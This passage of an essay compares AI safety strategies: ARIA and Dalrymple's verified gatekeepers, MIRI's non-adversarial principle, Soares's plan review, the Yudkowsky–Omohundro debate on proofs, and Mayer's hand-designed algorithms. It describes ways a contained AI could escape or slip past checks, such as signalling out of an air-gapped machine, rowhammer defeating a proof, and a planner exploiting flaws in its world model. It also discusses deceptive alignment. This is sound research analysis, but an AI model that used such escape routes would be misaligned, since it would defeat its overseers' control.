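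Dalrymple's 2022 plan was closer to MIRI's, because he wanted a defensive AI that would prevent a catastrophe while people worked out the deeper questions. ARIA's programme has since moved towards many separate defences, starting with software. This has the advantage of not needing a single powerful AI to do something drastic, but nobody expects verified firewalls alone to stop a reckless developer.

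### A verified gate around a planner that nobody understands

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* uses internet access to illustrate three ways of keeping an AI from doing harm. A directed AI can have full access because it wants to use it for good. A limited AI that gets a connection does nothing with it, because its programmers haven't approved that area for it to think about. An opposed AI may want to get online, but its builders have cut the cable and put its processors in a metal cage.

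Guaranteed safe AI relies mainly on opposition. Suppose the grid operator in ARIA's plan has a proof checker with no bugs and installs only controllers with a valid proof, but the AI that designs the controllers is a huge network nobody can read.

This would still fail MIRI's standard for a main plan. Under Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an AI and the people running it should never come into conflict. Builders should first ask how to make an AI that wouldn't try to escape. They may then add barriers as well, much as a nuclear power station has a concrete containment building although its core isn't meant to melt. ARIA's 2024 design relies on its barriers, because it treats the AI inside them as unsafe.

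The main argument for the principle is that if an AI is looking for a way past a barrier, the builders must have thought of every way it could find. Arbital gives the example of a disconnected computer that sends mobile phone signals by switching its memory in the right rhythm. People thought of that trick, and an AI might find others that they have not. Another argument is that the builders are responsible for everything the computer does, because they chose the code it runs, so running a program that works against them is a mistake even if it fails.

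MIRI's circle also had a quick test for this, which is to ask whether the AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-powerful. If its training works, the Scientist AI should pass because it has no preferences to act on. A CoEm should pass until somebody gives it a goal. Nobody knows whether the grid planner would pass, and its design is meant to make the answer irrelevant.

Dalrymple defends that choice. Researchers have many names for the ways a trained system might end up pursuing the wrong thing, such as "inner misalignment" and "deceptive alignment". He treats these as rival explanations of why a capable system might behave badly, and argues that if a checker rules out the bad behaviour itself, nobody needs to know which explanation is right.

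He also restricts what the untrusted AI can influence. To prove that no power line overheats at any level of demand, a verifier can split the range of demand into pieces and calculate a safe upper limit for each. The AI suggests where to split. The proof might take an hour with good suggestions and a year with bad ones, but trusted code calculates the limits, so no suggestion can lead to a proof of something false. Omohundro made the general point in a comment under *Provably Safe AI*, writing that even the most powerful AGI can't prove a falsehood or violate the laws of physics. Tegmark argued in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI* that if physics makes a harm impossible, it doesn't matter how smart the AI is.

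Omohundro is right about the checker, but a planner can cause harm without proving anything false if the model is mistaken. Suppose the grid model tracks the temperature of the lines but not of the batteries. A planner that searches hard for profit may find that extremely fast charging pays best. Its proof that no line overheats will be correct, but the batteries may catch fire. This requires no hostile intent, because a strong search tends to find plans that look good because the model is wrong. A commenter under Dalrymple's post who was trying to explain the plan listed this among the obvious difficulties, writing that whatever can find the policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

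Dalrymple's answer is the set of models. He hopes it will be wide enough that, for any trick, at least one model reveals it and the plan fails the check. This works only if someone included a model in which batteries can overheat.

Understanding the planner would help here, though how much depends on what it produces. A charging schedule is a short list of times and amounts, and an engineer who reads it may suspect a problem with the batteries without knowing anything about the network. The engineer could learn much less from reading a controller with thousands of weights, and almost nothing from reading a DNA sequence. The case for MIRI's stricter standard is strongest where people can't judge the output, which is also where the world model is hardest to write.

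The two sides are closer on principle than this suggests. Dalrymple said he would prefer a way to trust AIs as something like virtuous moral agents, and feared only that nobody would find one before AGI arrived. Arbital's principle allows barriers as a fallback. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he no longer cares what method anyone uses, as long as there is good reason to believe that an AGI powerful enough to matter won't kill everyone. A gatekeeper could in principle supply that reason. Yudkowsky and Dalrymple disagree about whether the gatekeeper's model can be good enough against a very strong search.

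### What Soares and Yudkowsky said about such plans

Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022) reviewed about a dozen approaches. It predates both Dalrymple's post and cognitive emulation, so it covers neither. Soares wrote most of it as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them.

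Soares judged plans by whether they dealt with what he called the sharp left turn, the point at which an AI's abilities start to work far outside its training but its good behaviour does not carry over. Drexler's plan, which divides work among separate AI services, was the closest to the later designs. Soares thought it would fail because either the services would lack what is central to intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He was glad that some people were trying to route around the problem in this way, but thought too few were working on the problem itself.

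Dalrymple answered this objection in the comments under his own post. He agreed that one part of his system, the planner, would have "enough AGI" in it, and said that formal specifications and model checking would point it in the right direction. He accepted that he was routing around the problem if the problem is to build something that humanity could defer to forever. He said his plan was a compromise because time was short and the theory wasn't ready. A commenter replied that Soares's problem was more modest than that, and was to get a system to learn things people don't know and use them for some impressive task without killing anyone. The commenter also saw a risk of a "shell game", in which each part of a design looks safe because the dangerous work is always supposed to happen in another part. Dalrymple's answer, that modelling the world would mostly organise science people already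 have and the planning stage would supply the ingenuity, puts all the danger in the component that nobody understands.

Soares was more favorable toward interpretability, which Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs. He wanted more of it, but thought it would solve the central problem only if the tools still worked after a jump in an AI's abilities, the AI's architecture happened to make it easy to aim, and people understood the AI deeply enough to aim it. He doubted all three conditions would hold. He thought his colleagues Kosoy and Garrabrant were working on the right confusions, but that such work would take about a century at the past decade's pace.

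Yudkowsky debated proofs with Omohundro in September 2021, in a group chat that MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Omohundro argued in 14 steps that people could define provable limits that block dangerous behaviour and still allow useful work, because proofs are quick to check (one 500-line Python checker could rapidly confirm 38,000 theorems) and AI was getting better at finding them. Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would be. Researchers might prove a limit on the rounding errors in a network's arithmetic, he said, but rounding errors, roughly, "weren't going to kill you". He saw a "great type-gap" between what anyone could prove about a mass of unlabelled numbers and what people want to be true of the world.

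Omohundro replied that the theorem should be about behaviour. He said that to keep a robot butler at home, engineers need a formal description of the robot's position and the boundaries of the property, and that this is a more careful version of what they already do. He expected a formal proof to be about five times as long as the informal argument, and admitted that he didn't know how to constrain an AI's use of language.

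Each of them has turned out to be partly right. AI has become far better at finding proofs, as Omohundro expected, and the most useful of these proofs are about how ordinary software behaves. Proofs about neural networks still cover only small networks and narrow properties, and nobody has proved a theorem about what a large model is trying to do. Language is still the gap, as Omohundro said.

In the same chat, an anonymous participant described something close to cognitive emulation a year and a half before Conjecture did. Developers would apply AI only to well-specified problems, and people would approve each action only if they understood why it was good. The participant hoped this would buy time to study early AGI. Yudkowsky answered that no AI of that kind is powerful enough to save the world, because people can't reliably judge the effects of, say, a DNA sequence. When the participant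 suggested automating only work that people know how to check, Yudkowsky compared it to strapping mechanical aids to a horse instead of building a car, and guessed that a rival with stolen code would finish 50 years sooner. Conjecture never rebutted this old objection that a safe system will be too weak. Leahy answered instead that governments have to stop the faster developers.

In the online supplement to their later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" They think a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because any proof might rest on a mistaken idea of how the world works. Their example is rowhammer, an attack in which a program rapidly rewrites the memory cells on either side of another cell and changes that cell by electrical disturbance,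 even though a proof may show that the program can't alter it. Dalrymple and Ammann accept that a guarantee is only as good as its model. Ammann responds by adding monitors and backups, while Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence.

### Designing the algorithms directly

A few people still want MIRI's ideal in its original form. Mayer's *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, a short post recruiting for an AI Safety Camp project, proposes designing the algorithms of intelligence by hand instead of growing them with gradient descent. The system would do one narrow, decisive task, such as uploading a human mind to a computer. Its algorithms would never change, and only its model of the world would grow. The current work is much smaller in scope and studies how a program could pick out useful actions (such as "grab object") and useful concepts (such as "tree")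 from what it observes.

On the four questions, Mayer's project matches MIRI's ideal almost exactly, but a long exchange in the comments shows how much work would remain even if it succeeded. One critic argued that either a programmer types in facts such as "tires are black", which would take forever, or the system learns them itself and fills up with unlabelled entries such as "entity 92852384 implies entity 8593483 with probability 0.36". Mayer chose learning and conceded that the result would be hard to read by default because the world is so large, but argued that someone who understands the learning algorithm could change it so that every world model it produces has certain properties, such as containing no simulated minds that might be dangerous.

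The critic replied that machine learning is already like this, because people wrote the training procedure and understand it completely, and the only mysterious part is what it puts into the weights. Replacing the weights with code doesn't necessarily fix that. An image classifier with 100 million weights is very hard to understand, and an equivalent program with 5 million lines and a million meaningless variable names is only a little easier.

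Mayer also pointed out that a designer who understands a search algorithm can limit how many steps ahead it looks. The critic answered that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes, and that it may take fewer than the intended one. The critic also worried that a well-understood algorithm would probably need much less computing power, so many more people could run it. Mayer agreed, and said the code must not leak. MIRI had a similar worry in 2018, when Soares feared that new foundations might speed up AI.

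Mayer and Dalrymple each keep part of MIRI's ideal. Mayer wants people to understand how the system learns and plans, but would accept a world model too large to read. Dalrymple would accept a planner people can't follow, as long as they can read the world model. MIRI wanted people to understand the learning and planning as well as the world model, and Soares concluded in a 2022 review that nobody, at MIRI or elsewhere, was close to achieving this.
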